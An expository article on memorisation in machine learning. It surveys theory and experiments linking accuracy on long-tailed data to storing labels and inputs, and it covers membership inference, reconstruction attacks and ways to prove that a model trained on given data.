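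Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for rare groups. In one of Feldman's calculations, a dataset has 5,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, and the training method can't raise any memorisation score above 0.5. This limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error with 50,000 training examples, and about 3.5 points with 10,000, because more of the kinds are singletons. Suppose a dataset combines 50,000 photographs from one group of people with 10,000 from another, and each group has its own 5,000 kinds. The limit then raises the error more than twice as much for the smaller group. Feldman cites experiments in which other researchers found the same pattern with both differential privacy and model compression, which shrinks a network to save memory and computing time.

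Reducing memorisation does not always lower accuracy. Becker and colleagues trained networks so that a random label prediction head could not succeed, which raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on CIFAR-100. They think the amount of data per class matters. When they tested this by training on fractions of ImageNet, the method helped only if the network had a large part of the dataset. It also helped a lot when they corrupted some of the training labels, as one would expect, since ImageNet has many examples per class that show the right label.

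Their results are hard to compare with Feldman's, because the head predicts random labels, while Feldman's score concerns an example's real label. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same while test accuracy fell. By the gap formula, the average memorisation score must have gone up, so the method did not reduce label memorisation there. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, so label memorisation did go down. The ImageNet result doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares a method with the best possible one. A network that is far from the best can memorise fewer labels and still improve for other reasons.

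### When memorising does harm

Memorising an exception can also remove the pressure to learn the right rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with cows and camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background is an easy clue to the label. A network learns this clue first and labels most of the training set correctly, but it gets the camels on grass wrong. If it cannot memorise these exceptions, it has to use the animal's appearance to fit their labels. But if each photograph also has irrelevant details of its own, the network can use those details to memorise the few exceptions. Its training error then reaches zero without it ever learning what a camel looks like.

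Under certain conditions, a linear classifier that memorises provably ends up labelling new examples by the background alone. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, neural networks trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 72.6% on the worst group. A training method that gives more weight to examples a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them lowered the average to 90.4% and raised accuracy on the worst group to 88.1%. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2% to 90.5%.

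This doesn't contradict Feldman's conclusion that limits on memorisation hurt rare groups, because his argument is about singletons whose labels the method can't work out from the other examples. The camels on sand contain enough information to label a camel on grass, so a network that memorises the camel on grass has missed something it could have learned. Bayat and colleagues also assume that the link between animal and background disappears at test time, while in Feldman's theorem the training and test data come from the same source.

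*Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) addresses the same question for high-dimensional statistical models with noisy answers. In that paper, a model overfits if its training error is well below the noise level. Whether a model should overfit depends on the prior, the distribution from which the true parameters come. The paper uses the prior to derive two noise thresholds, one for when overfitting is necessary for the best predictions and one for when it is harmful. These results are not specifically about long tails, but they support the view that there is no general rule for or against memorisation without assumptions about the data.

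Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object on more practical grounds that researchers lump together rare classes, unusual but valid examples, and errors. A privacy method designed to suppress errors may then discard unusual examples that matter for fairness. In Feldman's set-up, a method cannot separate valid singletons from useless ones, because a kind's count is the only evidence of how common it is. A real photograph contains more evidence. Somebody who looks at the half-hidden truck can see that trucks sometimes stand in long grass, and can recognise a double exposure as a camera fault. The theorem's limit therefore applies to methods that have only the counts, and outside knowledge could reduce the number of useless labels a network needs to memorise.

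### Combining memorised examples

In Feldman's account, memorising an example helps only with examples of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can also help with new combinations of rare features. In their theoretical setting, each example contains a few of many possible features, some common and some rare, and its label is the sum of those features' contributions plus noise. Most training examples contain at most one rare feature. Examples without rare features are enough to determine what the common ones contribute. In an example with one rare feature, that feature's contribution is then the only unknown, so a model that fits the label exactly also learns the contribution, up to the noise. The model can therefore predict the label of an example with several rare features that never appeared together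 in training.

They also tested this on small networks. Each input consisted of three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of the three numbers. Ten images of characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, each stood for a number from 0 to 9 and appeared in the training set exactly once. The test inputs contained two of these ten images together. A network that processed the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay kept this network from fitting the training set exactly and raised its test loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, so memorisation helped only when the design let the network combine what it had memorised.

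The result is suggestive but narrow. The test used the same images the network had trained on, so it measured whether the network could reuse memorised images in new combinations, not whether it could recognise new drawings of the same characters. Strong weight decay also changes more about a network than its ability to memorise. Zhou and colleagues note that their theory covers only linear models, and that memorising can hurt when rare features have wrong labels or happen to coincide with something irrelevant.

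### Labels without inputs

In the Zipf example, Feldman's theorem requires a network to label the 8,500 singletons correctly. With ten classes, their labels amount to about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. If the singletons were CIFAR-10 images, their raw pixels would take about 26 megabytes. The network needs to store enough about each singleton to recognise others of its kind, but the theorem does not require it to store the image or enough information to reconstruct it.

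Feldman notes that neural networks are known to memorise much more than labels, and that this is a greater risk to privacy. A further argument is needed to show that accuracy sometimes requires this additional memorisation. Brown and colleagues supplied one by constructing tasks in which the useful information is spread across the whole input.

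## When accurate learning must store whole inputs

To prove that a task forces a model to store its inputs, one first has to measure how much of them the model holds. Brown and colleagues used mutual information, which is how much seeing the model reduces uncertainty about the training data.

### Counting what a model holds

Write $X$ for the training set and $M$ for the trained model. The entropy $H(X)$ is the number of bits it takes on average to describe the training set to somebody who doesn't have it. $H(X \mid M)$ is the number it still takes once that person has the model. Mutual information is the difference:

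$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X \mid M).$$

If the training set is ten coin tosses and the model is a list of the first four, then $I(X;M) = 10 - 6 = 4$ bits.

This count also includes what the model has learned about trucks in general. To leave that out, Brown and colleagues condition on $P$, the true distribution that the data came from:

$$I(X;M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P).$$

This is what an observer who knows everything about the source but has not seen the training set can learn from the model. If the observer learns from the model that one of the training trucks had a dented left door, that information can only be about this particular sample.

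In the theorems, the learner knows how the data distribution $P$ is drawn, but not $P$ itself. A learner that knew $P$ could ignore the training set and write down the best classifier, so $I(X;M \mid P)$ would be zero.

### A cluster of ten bits

The main task is cluster labelling. Each input is a string of $d$ bits and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a few positions, and the remaining bits are chosen independently and uniformly at random for each example. The label is the cluster's number. The learner gets $n$ labelled examples and has to name the cluster of a new input, without being told which positions any cluster fixes.

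Here is an invented cluster with $d = 10$ that fixes three positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the cluster | | 1 | | | 0 | | | | 1 | |
| The one training example | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Somebody who knew the cluster would check only positions 2, 5 and 9. The learner has only the one training string. Even if it knew that the cluster fixes exactly three positions, the string would fit all 120 ways of choosing three out of ten equally well. The best it can do is compare the new input with the whole string. They agree in seven places, and an unrelated input would agree in five on average, so the match is mild evidence that the new input belongs to this cluster.

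To make that comparison later, the model has to store all ten bits. An observer who knows $P$ already knows three of them and can learn the other seven from the model. Those seven bits are random and unrelated to the label.

Ten bits are too few for reliable answers. Brown and colleagues ran experiments with $d = 1{,}000$ and 500 clusters, each of which fixes about 17% of the positions. With 500 training examples, about 316 of the clusters appear at least once. The next table gives a rough calculation of what happens if a model stores only some of the bits of one example from each of those 316 clusters.

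| Bits kept per example | Average matches with the right cluster | Average matches with a wrong cluster | New inputs given the wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 585 | 500 | 1% |
| 500 | 293 | 250 | 19% |
| 250 | 146 | 125 | 57% |

The right cluster has to match better than all 315 wrong ones. With all 1,000 bits, it leads the average wrong cluster by 85 matching bits, which is usually enough. With 250 bits the lead is only 21, and one of the wrong clusters will often match better by chance.

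### The bound

Dropping bits is only one way to make a model smaller. A cleverer method might store parities or averages, or something nobody has thought of. The theorem by Brown and colleagues covers all of them. For any $n$ and $d$ there are tasks in which every training method with an error within a small constant of the best possible satisfies

$$I(X;M \mid P) = \Omega(nd).$$

The symbol $\Omega(nd)$ means at least some fixed fraction of $nd$, however large $n$ and $d$ are. The training inputs contain $nd$ bits in total, so an accurate model must store a fixed fraction of the information in them, and this information is about the sample only.

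The proof turns learning into a game between two players. Alice holds $k$ examples, one from each of $k$ clusters, and sends Bob a single message. Bob gets a new input from one of the clusters and has to say which. Alice's message plays the part of the trained model. To name one cluster out of $k$, Bob needs about $\log_2 k$ bits of information linking the message to the new input. But the new input is a poor copy of Alice's example, because any given bit of the two agrees with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the share of positions a cluster fixes. A result from information theory says that a message with $b$ bits of information about one string has at most $\rho^2 b$ bits about such a copy. Spread over the $k$ examples, and leaving out small corrections for Bob's errors, this gives

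$$\log_2 k \le \frac{\rho^2}{k}\, I(X;M).$$

Brown and colleagues set $\rho^2$ to about $2 \ln k / d$, which makes the clusters just distinct enough for one example to be useful. Rearranging then gives $I(X;M) \ge kd/(2\ln 2)$, or about 72% of the bits in Alice's examples. Little of that is information about the clusters, since with a million bits per example and $k = 316$, a cluster fixes only about 3,400 positions.

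In the full learning task, the $k$ examples are the singletons. If there are as many equally common clusters as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons, so the proof can guarantee at most about 27% of $nd$.

The result depends on the useful signal being weak and thinly spread. If each cluster fixed half of its positions, the same inequality would require only about 33 bits per example, and a model could classify well from a few dozen stored positions. Whether real data force a model to store inputs therefore depends on how much of the evidence for a label comes from a few strong features. A truck's wheels and outline are strong evidence, and a network can learn that they matter from thousands of other photographs.

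### Storing the whole example

For the cluster task, Brown and colleagues prove that models must store a constant fraction of the singletons' bits. They conjecture that the true figure is nearly all of them. They do prove this stronger statement for a different task, in which the model predicts the next symbol of a sequence. As a method's error approaches the best possible, its model must contain essentially everything about a set of training examples whose expected size is a constant fraction of $n$:

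$$I(X_S; M \mid P) = (1 - o(1))\, H(X_S \mid P).$$

$X_S$ is that set, and $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks towards zero.

In this task, each cluster has a reference string of $d$ random bits. A training example consists of the cluster's name and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The label is the next bit, which may also be flipped. A new input can stop anywhere, so the model may have to predict any position. If the model has seen only one copy of the string, the best prediction for each position is the bit in that copy, even if noise flipped it. So an accurate model stores the copy, errors included, much as an autocomplete system that has seen a customer's address once would reproduce a typo in it.

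Conditioning on $P$ excludes stored information that counts as knowledge of the task, so the bound depends on the noise. With $d = 1{,}000$ and a 10% chance of a flip, a singleton has about 500 bits on average. An observer who knows the reference string learns only where the flips are, which is about 235 bits of information. Without noise, the model would store the same 500 bits, but all of them would count as knowledge of the task, so the bound would be zero.

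These models are much larger than the tasks require. For the cluster task, a learner that knew $P$ could list about 20 fixed positions for each cluster, and another cluster's input would match all 20 about once in a million tries. When $d$ is a million, this takes around 420 bits per cluster. A learner with a single example has to store a number of bits proportional to $d$.

As with labels, a learner can't tell which singletons will be useful later, so Brown and colleagues conclude that it may have to store the irrelevant details of useless examples too. This is bad for privacy, because the examples a model must store to be accurate are the unusual ones, along with the details peculiar to them.

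### Information that is present and information one can get out

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to recover the data. It is nearly the same for a plain copy of a 100,000-bit example and a copy encrypted with a 256-bit key, because an observer with unlimited time could try every key. The theorems therefore don't show whether an efficient attacker could recover the data, so Brown and colleagues tried to recover it from models trained on the cluster task.

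They trained two kinds of classifier on 500 examples of 1,000 bits each. One was logistic regression, which has a weight for every pair of input position and class, and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units. The attacker could submit any input and see the predicted probability of each class. The attacker also knew the labels of 20 singletons in the training set and tried to recover their inputs.

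One attack starts from a random string and goes through the positions in order, setting each bit to whichever value makes the target class more probable. The other tries both values of each bit in many random strings and chooses the value that more often makes the target class more probable. These are the averages over 20 repetitions, each with fresh data and fresh models.

| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
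|---|---|---|
| Error on the training set | 0% | 0% |
| Error on new inputs | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| Error on new inputs from clusters with one training example | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Bits recovered, one position at a time | 100% | 94.0% |
| Bits recovered, majority vote | 66.9% | 97.7% |

Clusters absent from the training set make up about 37% of the data and account for almost all of the high error on new inputs. Random guessing would recover 50% of the bits, and someone who knew every fixed position and guessed the rest would recover only about 59%, so the recovered strings must have come from the models.

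In one training run, the neural network stored inputs well before it could use them. After roughly 750 updates, the attack could already recover almost 90% of the singletons' bits, although the error on new inputs from singleton clusters had stayed near 100% until then.

The conditions were favourable to these attacks, however. The logistic regression has 1,000 weights for each class, one for every bit the attacker wants to recover, and the network has about 2.25 million weights for 500,000 bits of training data. The data also contains nothing else that the weights need to encode. The experiment shows that ordinary training can leave whole inputs in a model in a form that a simple attack can read, but it doesn't show that this happens with photographs.

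Brown and colleagues also assume that their clusters are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. They call this a significant simplification for images and language. Photographs of frogs and trucks, for example, share lighting, backgrounds and camera noise, and a network can learn from one class which details are irrelevant in another. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the theorem to hold without independence, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which.

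### More examples, less to store

With about $\log d$ examples of a cluster, a learner can identify the fixed positions and discard the rest. In the ten-bit cluster, a second training example would differ from the first in three or four positions, and each difference shows that a position is not fixed. The bound by Brown and colleagues counts only clusters with a single example, so it implies little about a dataset in which most clusters appear several times.

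Feldman and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to any number of examples per cluster and to real-valued inputs. They simplify the question to one cluster. The learner gets $n$ examples from it and has to tell new members of the cluster from background inputs. Their measure, excess memorisation, is $I(X;M \mid P)$, the information the model contains about the examples minus the information it contains about the cluster itself.

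The argument uses the same fact as Bob's game, that information weakens when it passes between two loosely related things. It goes as follows. An accurate model must carry some information about a new member of the cluster, or it could not recognise it. For an error rate $\alpha$, the minimum is

$$C_\alpha = (1-2\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

bits. The model's only source for this is the training examples, which resemble the new member only slightly. A strong data processing inequality makes this exact: whatever the model holds about the new member is at most a fraction $r_n$ of what it holds about the training examples. So it must hold at least $C_\alpha / r_n$ bits about the examples. At most a fraction $t_n$ of that can be information about the cluster, and the rest is excess:

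$$\text{excess memorisation} \ge \frac{1-t_n}{r_n}\, C_\alpha.$$

(When the inequality holds only approximately, there is a small correction.)

In the Gaussian version of the task, each cluster has a centre $\theta$ of $d$ random numbers. Each example is $a\theta$ plus random noise, and background inputs are noise alone. Feldman and colleagues choose $a$ of order $d^{-1/4}$, so that one example is just enough for good accuracy. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $a = 0.2$, a classifier that stores one example and measures how well a new input lines up with it is wrong about 2.3% of the time, and $C_\alpha$ at that error rate is about 5.2 bits. With one example, $r_1 = a^4 = 0.0016$, so any model this accurate holds at least about 3,200 bits about the example. At most 4% of that can concern the centre, which leaves about 3,100 bits of excess. The same calculation with ten examples gives about 310 bits,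 and with $n$ examples the bound is of order $d/n$.

A simple method comes close to this bound by averaging the $n$ examples and keeping only the first $d/n$ or so coordinates of the average. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise in each coordinate, so a tenth of the coordinates can give the same accuracy. Feldman and colleagues prove that this works for $n$ up to about $\sqrt d$. Beyond that, their lower bound still holds, but they know of no method that matches it.

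Storage falls much faster with $n$ in the cluster task with fixed bits, where the bound is of order $d/2^{2n}$. The matching method stores some of the positions in which all $n$ examples agree. Each extra example removes about half of the irrelevant positions from this set, so the share of fixed positions in it roughly doubles. The number of positions needed for a reliable match is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so it falls by about a factor of four. The table compares the two tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

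| Examples of the cluster | Storage with Gaussian clusters | Storage with fixed bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of it | all of it |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/256 |

The figures are relative to what a single example requires. They differ because one mismatch proves that a bit is irrelevant, while an estimate of a noisy number improves only gradually with more examples. In a third task, where each bit is slightly more likely than not to match the cluster's centre, storage falls like $d/n$ until $n$ reaches about $\sqrt d$. Soon afterwards, a majority vote in each position recovers the centre exactly, and excess memorisation drops to almost zero.

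Feldman and colleagues show that when a dataset has many clusters, each cluster adds to the total a model must store, by an amount that depends on how many examples the cluster has. With 500 equally common clusters and about 3,100 training examples, only about six clusters will be singletons, so the earlier bound guarantees very little. A typical cluster has six examples, and if the clusters are Gaussian, it still forces the model to store about a sixth as much as a singleton would. More data therefore reduces memorisation, but a model may still have to store a lot when there are several times as many examples as clusters.

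Gaussian clusters are closer than bit strings to the lists of numbers, called representations, that neural networks compute internally. Feldman and colleagues argue that data often form such clusters in these representations. If so, $d$ is the number of values in the representation, which may be far fewer than the pixels in a photograph. The model must then store part of the representation, and how much of the photograph one could rebuild from that part is a separate question.

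### Revealing which examples were used

Another group of results concerns stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters. This setting includes many linear models but not neural networks. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that accurate learners must reveal which examples they trained on, which is a weaker property than storing the examples.

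Conditional mutual information is defined by pairing each training example with a fresh one from the same source and hiding which of the two was used for training. It is the number of bits the model reveals about these $n$ hidden choices, so it can't exceed one bit per pair, however large the examples are. Ordinary mutual information can be the same for a model that stores one example in full and a model that stores a little about each of many. The conditional measure counts examples but doesn't measure how much of each one the model contains.

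Attias and colleagues study a task in which the model is a vector of length at most one, and training should point it in the average direction of the data. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. They show that, when the data have enough dimensions, every learner this accurate reveals on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits about its training set on some distribution. They also describe an efficient attacker who, knowing the distribution, can identify a number of training examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ while hardly ever mistaking an unseen example for one of them. If the learner uses no more data than it needs, this is a constant fraction of its training set. The attack works because the learner can find the average direction only from its examples, and each example tilts the vector slightly towards itself. In a space with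 very many dimensions, an unseen example lines up with the vector much less.

Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, call a learner traceable if someone can pick out its training examples in this way. For several ways of measuring distance, including ordinary Euclidean distance, they find a sharp change near the best error that differentially private methods can reach. At that error or above, some methods reveal no examples. Slightly below it, every learner that uses data efficiently is traceable on a constant fraction of its training set. This change does not occur in classification with simple families of rules, where an attacker can trace only a small fraction of a large training set.

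They also note that memorisation in the sense of Brown and colleagues does not arise in these convex problems. A small change to the parameters barely changes the loss, so a learner can round them to a coarse grid and output a model far too small to contain its training set. Such a model can still be traceable, meaning that someone can tell from it that a given example was in the training set, even though it doesn't hold enough information to reproduce that example.

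Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, dispute that even this much is necessary. For the same convex problem, they randomly project any learner's model into a space whose dimension grows only with $\log n$, add noise, and project it back. On average, the gap between the model's loss on the training data and on new data stays almost the same, and nobody can trace a constant fraction of the training examples without wrongly flagging many others. This doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues, because their theorem requires the model's vector to stay within a fixed length and the projected vector can be much longer. A small gap also doesn't imply a low loss, since a model that ignores its data has no gap. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) concludes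 from these results that whether memorisation is avoidable depends heavily on how it is defined and on the form in which the learner outputs its model.

In some cases, an attacker can turn tracing into recovery. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, consider an attacker who designs the data distribution as a list of candidates and then tests every one. With 100 training examples and a 1% tolerance for error, the list has a million entries. The test then needs a false alarm rate of around one in a hundred million, so that the candidates it flags are very probably all real training examples.

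An attacker cannot test every candidate input when there are exponentially many, so for the convex problem Levi and Dagan group the inputs into a manageable number of categories. The attacker reads one candidate per category directly from the model and tests only those. They prove that for every sufficiently accurate learner, there is some distribution on which this attack efficiently recovers a constant fraction of the training set exactly. The bounds of Brown and colleagues do not provide an efficient procedure. However, Levi and Dagan's attacker chooses the distribution to suit the learner and knows its parameters, and the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as $n^8$. With 100 training examples, that is $10^{16}$ values per input, before constants and logarithms.

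## What it takes to show that an input is stored

### A table with labels and no pictures

An invented model for the 100 frog and truck photographs is a table with one row per photograph, each holding a 20-bit hash and a 1-bit label. The hash is a short code that a fixed formula computes from the photograph's 3,072 pixel values. To classify an image, a program computes its hash and looks for it in the table. If the hash is there, the program prints the label from that row, and otherwise it prints "frog".

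The table takes 2,100 bits in all. It fits any labelling of the photographs unless two of them share a hash, which has about a 0.5% chance of happening with $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible hashes. It also memorises the truck labels in Feldman's sense, because a truck without its own row would almost certainly be labelled "frog".

But the table contains no images. There are $2^{24{,}576}$ possible images of this size, so about $2^{24{,}556}$ of them share each hash. Trying random images will produce one with the right hash after a million or so attempts, and it will look like coloured static.

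The table is more useful to somebody who has a list of likely images, such as the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, counting its test set. If that person looks up every photograph, the table flags the 100 true ones and about 6 false ones, since each of the other 59,900 has a 100 in 1,048,576 chance of matching a stored hash. The table can confirm a guess with only a few bits because picking one photograph out of 60,000 takes about 16 bits, and the pixels come from the list.

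The number of false flags grows with the length of the list. Among ten billion photographs there would be about 950,000 false flags, and almost no flagged photograph would be a true match. A 64-bit hash would make the table an almost perfect test, using 6,500 bits. The table still could not produce an image, because $2^{24{,}512}$ images would share each hash.

The example separates three claims that people make about trained models.

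| Claim | What the tester supplies | What has to come out | Hash table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fitting | A training image | Its recorded label | Succeeds |
| Membership | An image that may or may not be a training image | Whether it was one | Succeeds, with a few false flags |
| Reconstruction | Nothing about the particular image | The image itself | Fails |

### Ruling out other explanations

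Suppose someone claims to have recovered a picture of a truck in long grass from a real network's weights, and the picture looks like one of the training photographs. Before this counts as evidence of input memorisation, a tester has to rule out several other ways of getting the picture.

A method that reconstructs a training photograph from a model may have contained the photograph already. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier definition under which a string is extractable from a model if some efficient program outputs it when given the model. Taken literally, this definition makes every string extractable, because the program can contain the string and ignore the model.

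Attacks can also use information about the training set in less obvious ways. In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare ten attacks on image models. They report that existing attacks generate more images than they need and then keep those that best match the training set, which a real attacker could not do. Their own definition lets an attacker generate and discard any number of images, as long as the choice uses nothing from the training set and the final output is the same size as that set. Without the size limit, an attacker could output every possible image, which would include all the training images without revealing which they were.

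The tester also has to decide in advance how close a match must be. Recovered images are rarely exact, and any two photographs are alike in some respect, such as colour or brightness, so a tester who chooses the measure after seeing the output can nearly always find a match. A very loose measure doesn't help, even if it is fixed in advance. If the inputs are random bits and a match means agreeing with a training input on at least half of them, the chance that at least one of two random strings matches is at least three in four.

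Photographs of the same thing also tend to look alike. Many frog pictures show a green blob in the middle, so a method that draws green blobs will come close to some of them even if the network never trained on those pictures. To check for this, the tester retrains the network without the photograph that the output resembles and runs the same method. If the picture still appears, the network did not need the photograph to produce it. The memorisation score makes the same comparison for labels, and both tests need several training runs with the example and several without it.

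Some matches can arise by chance, and the tester can only judge this by counting attempts. If a method produces 10,000 pictures and the tester compares each with all 100 photographs, that is a million comparisons. If unrelated pictures pass the closeness rule once in 100,000 comparisons, about ten of the matches will be accidents. A reader who sees only those ten can't tell that they are accidents.

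### Failed attempts and guarantees

A method that recovers nothing proves nothing about what the weights hold, because a better method might succeed. Differential privacy, however, can set a real limit on recovery. Its bound on how much one example can change the resulting model also applies to whatever an attacker computes from the model. So for any attack and any one photograph,

$$\Pr[\text{copy} \mid \text{trained with it}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[\text{copy} \mid \text{trained without it}] + \delta,$$

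where "copy" means that the attack outputs a close copy of the photograph, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance that most practical versions of the guarantee include.

Suppose the photograph is a portrait, and that an attack on a model trained without it would produce a close copy once in a billion tries. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3,000, so training on the portrait raises the chance to at most about three in a million, plus $\delta$. For a label with ten possible values, the chance of guessing correctly is already 10%, and 3,000 times 10% is more than 100%, so the same bound doesn't limit an attack that recovers the label. A guarantee that is much too weak to prevent label memorisation can therefore still rule out the recovery of inputs, because a whole input is much harder to guess.

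The bound can't go below $\delta$, and it applies to only one example at a time. If the portrait appears five times in the training set, the exponent becomes $5\varepsilon = 40$ and the bound is useless.

### Membership tests

Membership inference is the most common way to test what a network reveals about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A referee draws a training set at random, trains a network on it and tosses a coin. The coin decides whether the referee gives the attacker an example from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the network and has to say which kind it is.

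The simplest attack uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so the attacker calls an example a member if its loss is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network that had trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and reached 92% test accuracy. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were members, because easy images have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them.

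Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of a privacy attack. One attack might identify 0.1% of people with certainty and guess at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous to anyone. They therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds while it wrongly flags very few non-members, for example one in a thousand.

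"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" tests whether an example was in the training set by comparing networks trained with and without it. The attacker trains a few hundred networks, half of them on sets that include the example, and records the probability that each one gives to its recorded label. After rescaling, these probabilities form two bell curves. The attacker then calculates how likely the target network's rescaled probability is under each curve and uses the ratio to decide. On CIFAR-10, this test found 8.4% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 2.2% at a rate of 0.001%. The loss attack, which uses only the target network's loss on the example, found none at either rate.

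Like the memorisation score, this test uses only the network's answer for the recorded label. A successful membership test is therefore good evidence that the example affected that answer, but not that the weights hold its 3,072 pixel values, because the tester supplied those.

False positives also matter more as the number of non-members among the candidates grows. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, a test that finds 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 2,100 members and 25 non-members, so 99% of its flags are right. With ten million non-members and the same rates, it would flag about 10,000 of them, and only 17% of its flags would be right.

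### Lookalikes

Those rates are averages over ordinary non-members. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested non-members that closely resemble a member. They took the training images that a test had flagged most confidently and searched a second public dataset for images of the same class that the network represented in nearly the same way. On these lookalikes, with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, one test's false-positive rate rose from 0.003% to about 5.5%, and the rate for the test by Carlini and colleagues rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%.

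They also altered non-member images slightly, so that the network's activations for them moved closer to those for a flagged image. In some cases this raised the false-positive rate by a factor of several thousand. Two images with nearly the same activations in the network's last layers get nearly the same output, so a test that uses only the output can't tell them apart.

Rezaei and Liu conclude that these membership tests can identify a group of similar images that the network has memorised, but not which image in the group it trained on. This fits Feldman's theory well, because the coupling that makes a memorised image of a truck useful for recognising similar trucks also makes the tests flag images of those trucks as training data.

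Their figures are close to a worst case, because they chose the lookalikes for their similarity and their networks generalised poorly, with test accuracy of 58% and 75% on CIFAR-10. But lookalikes are the relevant comparison in a dispute over one particular photograph. Rezaei and Liu cite a similar problem in forensic firearm matching. Examiners had a false-positive rate of 0.02% when the gun that fired the bullet was always among their samples, and 1.5% in a study where it might be missing.

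### When nobody can retrain the model

Everything above assumes that the tester can train networks without the example. A photographer who suspects that a company trained a model on their work can't do that, because they don't know what else was in the training set and retraining a large model would cost far too much. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that in this situation nobody can establish a membership test's false-positive rate, so the test can't prove to a court that the model was trained on the work.

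Researchers have tried several substitutes for retraining. One is to run the test on material published after the model's training data was collected, since the model can't have trained on it. But new articles cover new events, which alone may raise the model's loss on them. Comparing articles from just before and just after the collection date reduces this difference, but it only works for material from around that date. The developer may also have last copied a given website a year before that date, in which case the articles from just before it weren't in the training set either.

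Another substitute compares a model's loss on a published text with its loss on unpublished drafts. This fails because publishing a text changes the rest of the training data, even if the text itself is left out. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A company then trains a model on the web after removing every excerpt from the books. The model will still have a lower loss on the "Harry Potter" version than on the "Leo Osborne" version, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

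The test's false-positive rate is also hard to estimate from a single network, because training involves chance and a particular network may have an unusually low loss on one image it never trained on. Suppose this happens in half of training runs for the disputed image and never for any other image. The test then wrongly flags the disputed image half the time, but a tester who has only one finished network and checks it on other images will estimate a false-positive rate of zero.

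Zhang, Das and colleagues find three methods that do work. One is to plant a random canary, a meaningless string that the owner draws from a large set $\mathcal{X}$ before publishing. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. Later, the site checks the model's loss on every possible number and sees where the true one ranks. If the model did not train on the article, the choice of number had no influence on the model, so the true number is equally likely to be at any rank. The chance that it ranks among the best $k$ by luck is at most

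$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

The probability that the number ranks first among a billion by chance is one in a billion. The tester doesn't need to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the tester's own draw of the number. The argument fails if someone copies the number to another page that the model trains on.

Watermarking works in a similar way for text. The owner uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list and publishes text that slightly favours green words. A model that trains on enough of this text tends to favour them too, and a tester with the key can calculate how unlikely that preference would be by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite an example passage with 28 green words, where about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this result is $7 \times 10^{-14}$.

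The third method is to extract the data itself from the model. If a short prompt makes a language model print a long passage from an article, the probability of a coincidence is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each word in a 50-word passage had just one plausible alternative, there would be about $10^{15}$ continuations, and the probability of a coincidence after 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion. This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that all continuations were equally likely, and nobody can really count them, but a coincidence would still be very unlikely if the estimate were wrong by a large factor.

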